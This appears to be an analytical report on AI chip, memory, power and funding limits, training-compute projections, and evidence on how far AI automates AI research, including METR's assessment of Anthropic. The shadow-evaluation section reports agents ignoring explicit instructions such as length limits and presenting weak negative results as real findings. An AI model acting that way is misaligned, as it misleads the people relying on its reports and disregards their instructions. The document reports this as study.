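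So far chips have run short before power. TSMC sent teams to American data-centre sites to check on construction and electricity supply, and Wei said the results were good. After allowing for power and its customers' finances, the company still found more demand than it could supply. TSMC wants to reassure its investors, but it also has a strong reason to check carefully, since it would be left with idle fabs if the data centres never opened. Local delays are still possible, and Ganglani reports that bottlenecks in data-centre construction are one reason investors fear a slowdown.

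Power could still become the limit later, because AI companies are growing faster than Epoch assumed in 2024. In its central estimate that year, about 30 gigawatts would be available to all AI data centres in the United States in 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and outside forecasters expect it and Anthropic to have five or six each by the end of 2026. Together they would already have over a third of the 30 gigawatts, though some of their data centres may be abroad.

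### Money

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is almost 1% of world output and takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, whose capital spending has been growing about 70% a year. They can't sustain that growth for long from existing profits, so they need much more AI revenue or more borrowing.

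Borrowing has become more expensive as interest rates rise. According to onvista, the consultancy Gartner warns of write-downs on projects worth $3.5 trillion and expects 80% of the smaller companies that specialise in AI data centres to fail or be bought. But customers are still competing for scarce chips, which suggests that supply is currently a tighter limit than financing.

Memory is therefore probably the main limit on growth now, with advanced wafers close behind through 2028. Money would probably be the next limit, if AI revenue doesn't grow fast enough to support budgets well above $1 trillion. Power is harder to place in this order. It could delay particular sites at any time, but companies can usually build a power station sooner than a fab.

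### How a laboratory outgrows world supply

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's stock if the company raises its spending faster than other buyers and takes a larger share of the chips.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at the end of 2025. Manufacturers had by then sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, so OpenAI had about 10–15% of the operational total. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20%. These two companies, xAI, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta had less than half in total. The remaining chips run things like recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and image and video generators. These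 estimates are uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which don't disclose how they divide their chips.

The leaders can therefore grow faster than the world's total compute, but only for a few years. In Epoch's illustration, two companies that together hold 20% of world compute grow fourfold a year while the total triples. Their combined share rises by a third each year and reaches roughly 80% within five years. The limit would come sooner if more companies grew at that pace. If the five largest developers did so from a combined share of 45%, they would need the world's entire supply in less than three years.

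Once a company can't increase its share of the world's compute, its own compute grows only as fast as the total. Epoch calculates that the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep compute growing fourfold a year, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $4 trillion by 2029, roughly 4% of world output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

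If spending levelled off instead, compute would keep growing for a while. When the world's stock of computing power triples in a year, two thirds of the stock at the end of that year is new. Suppose buyers then spend the same amount every year, computing power per dollar rises by 30% a year, and nobody retires old chips. The stock grows about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, with annual growth approaching 1.3-fold.

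Developers can also keep training compute growing for a while after growth in their total compute slows, by running training for longer or using a larger share of their chips for it. But a run that lasts a year doesn't benefit from better training methods developed during that year.

### How sharp will the slowdown be?

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, calculated how much limited funding would slow the growth of training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips that could together perform 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The site that OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas, for 2026 would perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

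Most of the increase came from larger budgets. A training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated the cost of the Abilene system at $22–28 billion. At that rate of increase, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he thought barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI became far more useful. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. By his estimates, the compute of training systems would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and growing another 2,000-fold would take until about 2050.

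A commenter on the essay calculated growth from chip production instead. He multiplied the annual growth in performance per unit of chip area (1.35-fold), in the area of AI chips produced (1.65-fold) and in the share used for one training run (1.5-fold). The result, about 3.3-fold a year, is close to Nesov's.

The two methods differ more about what happens afterwards, since the share of chips used in one run must eventually stop growing. The reader thought growth in chip production would slow to about 1.3-fold a year as AI chips used up the spare capacity in fabs, and hardware improvement to about 1.2-fold, which gives 1.56-fold a year overall. Over ten years, that compounds to 85-fold growth, compared with 29-fold at 1.4-fold a year.

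The reader suggested that part of the gap came from profit margins. If buyers stop raising their budgets, chip companies may have to cut prices, so the same money would buy more compute. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them entirely would give a one-time gain of about 2.5-fold, which is less than three years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. He is right that this can't explain a difference lasting decades, but it would be a significant gain over the next five years.

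Money or chips will limit growth, whichever runs out first. The order books of 2026 suggest that chips will be the limit for the next few years, so the reader's method is currently more useful than Nesov's. That would reverse if investors lost confidence.

In 2026 Nesov made a new projection, this time year by year, for the largest pretraining runs. He assumed that a run lasts three months and uses chips at 40% of their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

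| Year of model | Power used for the run | Training compute | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.0× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2.2× |

Training compute grows about 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, or 3.9-fold a year (about 0.6 orders of magnitude). Growth then slows to 2.2-fold a year (0.35 orders of magnitude) from 2028 to 2031, for a total of 11-fold over that period.

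The slowdown comes later and is sharper than it appears from the three-year average. Growth stays close to fourfold a year until the 2029 model, then drops to about 1.7-fold a year. Compute rises by 1.8 orders of magnitude between the 2026 and 2029 models, but by only 0.4 in the following two years.

Growth in a leading company's total chip power slows before growth in its training compute, because developers train each model on chips they installed earlier. Nesov expects that power to roughly triple in 2027, to 10 gigawatts, and then to grow about 1.7-fold in 2028, to 17 gigawatts. The 2029 training run would be the first on NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which do several times as many 8-bit operations as the Blackwell chips used for the 2028 run. A one-year delay in Rubin's delivery could move much of the fourfold jump in training compute from 2029 to 2030.

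Nobody outside the companies knows how large even the 2026 training runs are, and Nesov has already lowered his estimates substantially. In 2025 he calculated that the Abilene system could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, and that a 2028 system could use 5 × 10²⁸. His later estimates are about a third of the first figure and two fifths of the second, even though they assume faster, lower-precision arithmetic. They cover only pretraining, so a company that also does a lot of reinforcement learning would use more compute in total.

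### How earlier forecasts have held up

Epoch's 2024 study correctly identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main limits on chip production, and expected production to grow by 30–100% a year. It underestimated how much wafer supply would limit production, and power hasn't yet become the limit it expected. Its estimate that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be physically possible by 2030 still looks reasonable. Nesov projects that a company will actually do a run of that size about a year later. Epoch's separate median estimate of chip supply would be enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That estimate now looks optimistic, since memory makers expect to be short of capacity for the whole period.

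In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would also slow because larger increases in compute take longer to carry out. Companies can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but they need one to two years to build a data centre and four to five for a new fab. Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a system and seeing what it earns. If investors wait for those earnings before paying for the next increase, the delays add up. If the trend at the time had continued, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expected the delays to push that to about 2035.

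The slowdown hasn't come yet. Epoch started from growth of about 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's compute spending, but OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Chipmakers' schedules confirm the long lead times, but buyers have responded by committing money years before they know the returns, which Epoch assumed they would avoid. This keeps compute growing for now, but if revenue falls short, companies will have far more invested in projects they can't easily cancel.

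Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has done well so far. He expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading company's share of world compute to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's share of 10–15% at the end of 2025 is consistent with that. Spending has grown faster than he forecast. He expected spending on data centres to be $600 billion in 2026 and to reach $1 trillion only in 2027.

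The part of his forecast that matters most here hasn't been tested. He expected the world's compute to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027 and the leading company's 3.4-fold. After that, he expected wafer shortages to cut the growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, world compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year.

That matches the rate Nesov projects after 2029 and is close to the reader's 1.56. The agreement is encouraging, but the three estimates aren't independent. The reader started from the same growth rates as Dean, and Nesov based his projection for later years on an industry estimate of world AI compute, which depends on many of the same fabs. If TSMC's expansion goes unusually well, all three estimates will be too low.

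### Export controls and legal limits

Governments can also make chips scarce for particular developers, as American export controls already do for Chinese companies. Dean expected China to keep about 12% of the world's AI compute through 2027 despite these controls, because of smuggling, weak enforcement and domestic production. However, he thought Chinese chips would remain about three years behind NVIDIA's. A Chinese developer can therefore face a severe shortage while world supply is still growing quickly, and tighter enforcement would worsen that shortage much faster than any new fab could ease it.

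Unlike a chip shortage, a legal cap on training runs would only stop the largest runs from growing. Developers could still use their other chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, unless the law covered those uses too. In the July 2026 letter, AI company employees asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated research, and a cap would be one way to do it. A cap could take effect well before 2028, and a government could lift it immediately, which it could not do with a fab shortage.

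## How much AI research can AI systems do on their own?

The largest training runs should keep growing quickly until about 2029, so AI systems have two to three years to take over most AI research before chip supply slows that growth. AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic, but people still direct the work. The company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025. When other researchers had AI agents work on two open research questions without help, the agents did all the engineering but produced papers that experts firmly rejected.

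AI systems can do research with very different amounts of independence. In assistance, a researcher runs the project and delegates parts of it, perhaps asking an AI system to program a new variant of the Muon optimizer and then checking the code. In autonomous work on a set task, a person supplies the goal and a way to score it, and the AI system does the rest. For example, it might get a training script and a target loss, and spend two days looking for changes that reach the target with less compute. In mostly autonomous research, AI systems would also decide that the optimizer was worth studying, choose which experiments to run, and judge whether the result was good enough to change the company's next training run. The premise that autonomous AI research could arrive before chip supply limits growth refers to this last kind, but assistance and work on set tasks can speed up research a great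 deal in the meantime.

### Writing and running code

Coding is the most automated step of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes much of this code while the engineer directs and reviews it. Output per engineer was flat until 2025, rose when Claude began running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, once models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

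Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the hardest and most loosely described coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. These figures are Anthropic's own and unaudited, and the company published them days after filing to go public. Anthropic added in its August risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that enters the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

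Outsiders have found it hard to measure how much time this saves. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, has run trials comparing how quickly software developers work with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models speed developers up, unlike the models of early 2025, but also that its trial method had become unreliable.

### Designing experiments and judging results

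Most tests of AI research ability use tasks that a program can score. RE-Bench gives agents seven machine learning engineering problems, and PostTrainBench has them post-train small language models to answer questions better. Neither benchmark can show whether an agent would choose a good hypothesis or recognise that an approach has failed.

Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to academic reviewers. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. The main ACL conference on language research accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Acceptance is weak evidence because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can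 also submit many papers and publicise only the successes.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced a more demanding test called a shadow evaluation. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the findings. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model usage, credits for renting GPUs, a computer and web access. It had to produce a paper worthy of a top AI conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

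The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The highest individual mark was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the higher-scoring paper. The reviewers thought the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The two agents completed all the engineering without human help. Their initial ideas were reasonable and closely resembled the original authors' ideas, but they failed at testing them. They used small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated themselves, decided that their hypotheses were false, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on the paper's length.

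Mid-2026 models were apparently better at recognising bad research than at fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems. In dozens of rounds, the agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they responded by adding caveats to the text.

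The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the work. They might also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Lack of time is an unlikely explanation for the failures, because the agents finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, although a human team might also have failed to complete in six days a project that took its authors months. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The result is therefore good evidence that the public models of mid-2026 couldn't be trusted with an open research question, though Anthropic has since released stronger models.

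### Choosing questions and deciding what to train

The shadow evaluations gave agents a research question, so they did not test the first step of research, which is choosing one. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes experiments in which agents chose their own questions and an AI critic challenged their plans. The critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agents adopted most of them. It changed how the agent tested or measured the answer in every run, but never which question the agent had chosen. In one run, it pointed out that a supposed finding followed mathematically from the set-up. In another, it got the agent to count false alarms and misses on data from later years instead of measuring how smooth some curves were. An AI reviewer still asked for major revisions to that run's draft, and gave it 3 out of 5 for novelty and 2 out of 5 for generality.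 Agents can evidently find questions they are able to work on, but there is much less evidence that they can find important ones.

The most expensive decision in AI research is what to include in the next large training run, because a mistake can waste months of computing. METR studied this step at Anthropic in autumn 2026. It found that AI systems couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

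OpenAI reported something similar for post-training in July 2026, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's 81-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this. The time saved is valuable, but OpenAI claimed only that Sol helped with the work, not that it did the work on its own.

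### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up research at a frontier company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and AI use, and they held about fifteen interviews. They did not try the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

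The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, much as the Rosetta Stone scale does. METR found that Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast on this index after October 2025 as before. The table shows this estimate alongside others for Anthropic.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | Growth in AECI for Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
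| METR, other analysis choices | Growth in AECI | 1.1–2.9× |
| METR, with all developers' models | Growth in AECI | 1.4× |
| METR, overall judgement | Improvement on well-specified tasks | about 2×, possibly nearer 1.3× or 3× |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Acceleration without the newest unreleased models | 1.7× |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Their own productivity compared with having no AI | about 12× |

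METR's main figure is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included newer unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. They make the change look more like a lasting increase in speed than a single jump, but outsiders can't test them.

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A capability index has no natural unit, so its scale depends on an assumption about how much harder the difficult tasks are than the easy ones. The larger the assumed gaps between hard tasks, the more progress the same scores imply for recent models. When METR changed this assumption, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. On the public benchmark evidence alone, Anthropic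 might have sped up only slightly.

Including other companies' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were. Alternatively, its models may have had less training aimed at benchmarks than its rivals' models. The first explanation would make the higher figure less credible and the second would make it more credible, but METR couldn't tell which was right.

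The overall judgement also rests on evidence that Anthropic did not allow METR to publish. Most of METR's team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They had considered a large acceleration unlikely, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on growth in compute. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's conclusion gains some credibility because its staff saw the private data and moved away from their expectations.

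### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Compute was still growing and making models better, but it wasn't growing any faster than before.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025. By October 2026, it attributed a majority of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but called this figure very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff don't agree on AI's share. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and more compute for experiments may also have helped.

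The staff's estimates of their own productivity are much higher than METR's estimate for the company. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's output is different from a company's progress. In its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) had already given such surveys little weight because of their small samples, the framing of their questions and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up.

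Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers an earlier report of a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. Taken literally, the report would mean that AI was as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including time spent in meetings and thinking. The writer thought this very unlikely.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. That agrees with the chip forecasts, in which growth stays fast through 2027. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. A twelve-month outlook also can't show what would happen after 2029.

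### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

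Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the two findings that matter most here, the share of the acceleration due to AI and the lack of bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free AI tokens from the company. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

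The published measure has its own weaknesses. The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of them. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. But METR lists reasons it may have underestimated the change, including signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. The assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by a similar amount.

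### Have AI systems found compute multipliers?

Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so if the acceleration is real, better software must account for all of it. Ajeya Cotra used this reasoning to estimate how much faster the company must be finding compute multipliers. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose software and compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. If the total pace doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, software's contribution must triple, from a half to one and a half. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates a two- to threefold increase, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. At that rate, if the compute needed for a given capability used to fall threefold a year, it would now fall between ninefold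 and 27-fold. This reasoning assumes that each additional point on the AECI takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, which the published evidence can't establish. It is also an inference about what Anthropic must have found, with no specific method identified.

Public tests give more direct evidence, but on a much smaller scale. Anthropic regularly asks its new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Those are impressive gains on a set task, but a developer can't expect a 52-fold gain in a frontier training run, because engineers have already removed most of the waste. Such runs typically use 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, so even perfect code could speed up the same calculation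 only two- to threefold. Faster code, like FlashAttention, isn't strictly a compute multiplier, but it helps a company short of chips just as much.

Agents have had more success with the training method itself in small models. Kirgis and colleagues list several examples:

- In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible, agents run by the company Prime Intellect searched through training configurations and beat the human baseline.
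- Autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit the training code of a small Transformer and run many short trials, which a program judges on a fixed measure of loss or efficiency.
- A system called the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher used parallel agents to find better ways of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. It outperformed the human researchers in a limited comparison.
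- AIDE2 works on the research process, changing the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeping the changes that score better on separate benchmarks.

The speedrun and autoresearch come closest to an AI system finding its own compute multipliers. But, as with ordinary Muon, gains found in small models may not carry over to large ones, and an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by chance. Someone still has to work out which changes to trust in a run that uses millions of times as much compute.

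In each of these cases, people chose the problem and the measure of success before the agent began. The tests therefore show that AI systems can find efficiency gains on their own when working on set tasks. Anthropic's records might show whether AI systems have found large gains for frontier models, but the company treated METR's estimates of algorithmic progress the same way as the rest of the sensitive evidence.

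### How can AI double the pace without doing research alone?

AI could double a company's rate of progress even if agents can't complete a decent research project on their own. METR measured AI's effect when people choose the goals and correct the mistakes, while Kirgis and colleagues tested agents with nobody to correct them.

Suppose a research project takes ten days, with seven spent on programming, running and debugging and three on choosing the idea, designing the experiment and interpreting the results. If AI reduces the seven days to half a day, the researcher finishes in three and a half days, almost three times as fast, even though the AI system couldn't have done the project by itself. An Anthropic researcher described this kind of gain to METR. Brinsa reports that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far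 more ideas.

However, engineering help can only speed up research so much. In this example, even instant programming would leave three days of work, so the researcher could become at most 3.3 times as fast. A 12-fold gain would require saving eleven hours out of every twelve, including most of the time spent thinking.

Cotra argues that Anthropic's progress requires a gain of roughly that size. Finding new methods depends on experiment compute as well as on researchers. If the two matter equally and only the researchers get faster, they must work four to nine times as fast to find methods two to three times as fast. She very tentatively raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this fits the staff's own estimate of 12.

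If she is right, AI at Anthropic must already be saving researchers much of the kind of thinking that agents did badly in the shadow evaluations. That is possible, since the company's internal models are newer than Opus 4.8. Researchers may also need less judgement about which experiments to run if they can program all of them, as long as they have enough chips to test them.

The acceleration could also be smaller than the main estimate. If the pace were 1.3 times the old one, which wouldn't surprise METR, software progress would have to be only 1.6 times as fast. By Cotra's method, before her adjustment for harder ideas, researchers would need to be about 2.6 times as fast, and help with engineering alone could make them so. A larger actual speedup at Anthropic would therefore be stronger evidence that its AI systems are good at more than coding.

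Kirgis and colleagues plan new shadow evaluations that could help settle this, using more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents still design poor experiments and stick with them, a large share of research will still need people, even as the work around it speeds up. If they start producing papers that experts would accept, AI systems may be moving quickly from assisting with research to doing it mostly on their own.

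### What the companies are aiming for

In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models improve, Anthropic defines a level of acceleration that it treats as dangerous, called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." The company crosses this threshold if overall capabilities are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause.

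In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. A private version of the report put the central estimate just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before its stock market debut in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has met it. The definition is about speed, so the company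 could meet it while people were still choosing every important experiment.

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make further progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and says it is "making strong progress" towards one, according to The Indian Express. The target date is about a year before the expected slowdown in training compute. The description doesn't specify how much of the work people would still do, so OpenAI could meet its target with a very good agent for set tasks or with a system that runs most of its own research.

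Both companies are pursuing automation while saying the field should slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability progress, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Anthropic had said in June that it would slow or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify.

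## Can more researchers make up for limited experiment compute?

AI systems could give a company far more research labour than it could hire, but testing the new ideas would still take chips. If researchers worked ten times as fast with the same experiment compute, the two formulas forecasters usually use predict that software would improve about 2.4 or 3.5 times as fast. The predictions differ much more for larger increases in labour, because one formula has no upper limit and the other can level off below six times today's pace.

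### Competing uses for chips

Human researchers need AI chips only for their experiments, but AI researchers also run on them. A company that automates its research has to divide its chips between running the AI researchers, testing their ideas, training the next model and serving customers. The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a new model. Denain and Wu explain in an article for Epoch AI that this run follows a long period in which the company runs experiments at various scales, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases.

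Every way of freeing chips has a drawback. If the company runs more copies of its AI researcher, each copy has less compute for experiments. If it takes chips away from serving customers, it loses some of the revenue that pays for new ones. If it postpones the next training run, its AI researchers stay at their present level for longer.

### Two formulas for research progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses what economists call a Cobb–Douglas formula:

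pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

The formula sets the pace of research at labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means the speed of the staff, compute means experiment compute, and both equal 1 at today's levels. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If labour rises tenfold and compute stays the same, the pace rises by 10^0.55, or about 3.5-fold. Greenblatt thinks that ten times as many people would help much less than the same people working ten times as fast. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. He also finds a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible, with the compute exponent making up the rest. Tenfold labour would then raise the pace about fivefold or twofold, respectively.

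METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research, which fits the formula, since 3.5^0.55 is about 2. Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes more, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of it to algorithms, so software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which would require researchers to work 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, ten times the gain it had reported for Mythos Preview. Greenblatt considers that far too high. In his formula, it would require a labour exponent of about 0.25, below the range he finds plausible.

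The other formula allows for a bottleneck. Economists call it CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, and the elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers. With an elasticity of 2, companies would use about 20% more chips per researcher, and with an elasticity of 0.7, only about 7% more. When the elasticity is below one, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the other. Above one, they are substitutes. If both inputs have equal weight,

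pace of software progress = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity. An elasticity of one makes ρ zero and turns the formula into Cobb–Douglas, while an elasticity of about 0.7 makes ρ about −0.4.

With ρ = −0.4 and ten times the labour, the labour term is 10^−0.4, or about 0.40. The compute term is still 1, so the average of the two is 0.70 and the pace is 0.70^−2.5, or about 2.4 times today's. As labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks toward zero and the average falls toward 0.5, so the pace can't exceed 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7 times today's.

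| Speed of researchers, with compute fixed | Cobb–Douglas (0.55 and 0.45) | CES, ρ = −0.2 | CES, ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 30× | 6.5× | 4.1× | 3.2× |
| 1,000× | 45× | 10× | 4.9× |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32× | 5.7× |

The choice of formula matters even more to a company that loses chips. If its experiment compute fell to a tenth, the Cobb–Douglas formula implies that researchers working 6.6 times as fast could restore the old pace. With ρ = −0.4, no amount of labour could raise the pace above 57% of its old level.

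These examples assume that labour needs no chips, which stops being true once AI systems do the research. If doubling the chips that run AI researchers also doubled labour, then under the Cobb–Douglas formula a company would progress fastest by using 55% of its research chips to run AI researchers and 45% for experiments. Halving its research chips would then halve labour, experiment compute and the pace of progress. AI researchers could still make up for the loss if they needed fewer chips to run or became better at their work.

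### The compute-bottleneck objection

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes the argument that limited chips would prevent a research boom. On this view, machine learning is experimental, so researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they test it. They can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. The remaining ideas also get harder to find and take more experiments, so progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually slows.

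Epoch AI made this argument more precise with the CES formula. Researchers had no good estimate of ρ for AI, so Epoch used one from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That gives the 5.7-fold ceiling. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling from about twofold to a hundredfold.

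Davidson thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers better or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers that he cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. That is a small sample of guesses, but it concerns gains in researcher quality, which the factory data don't cover.

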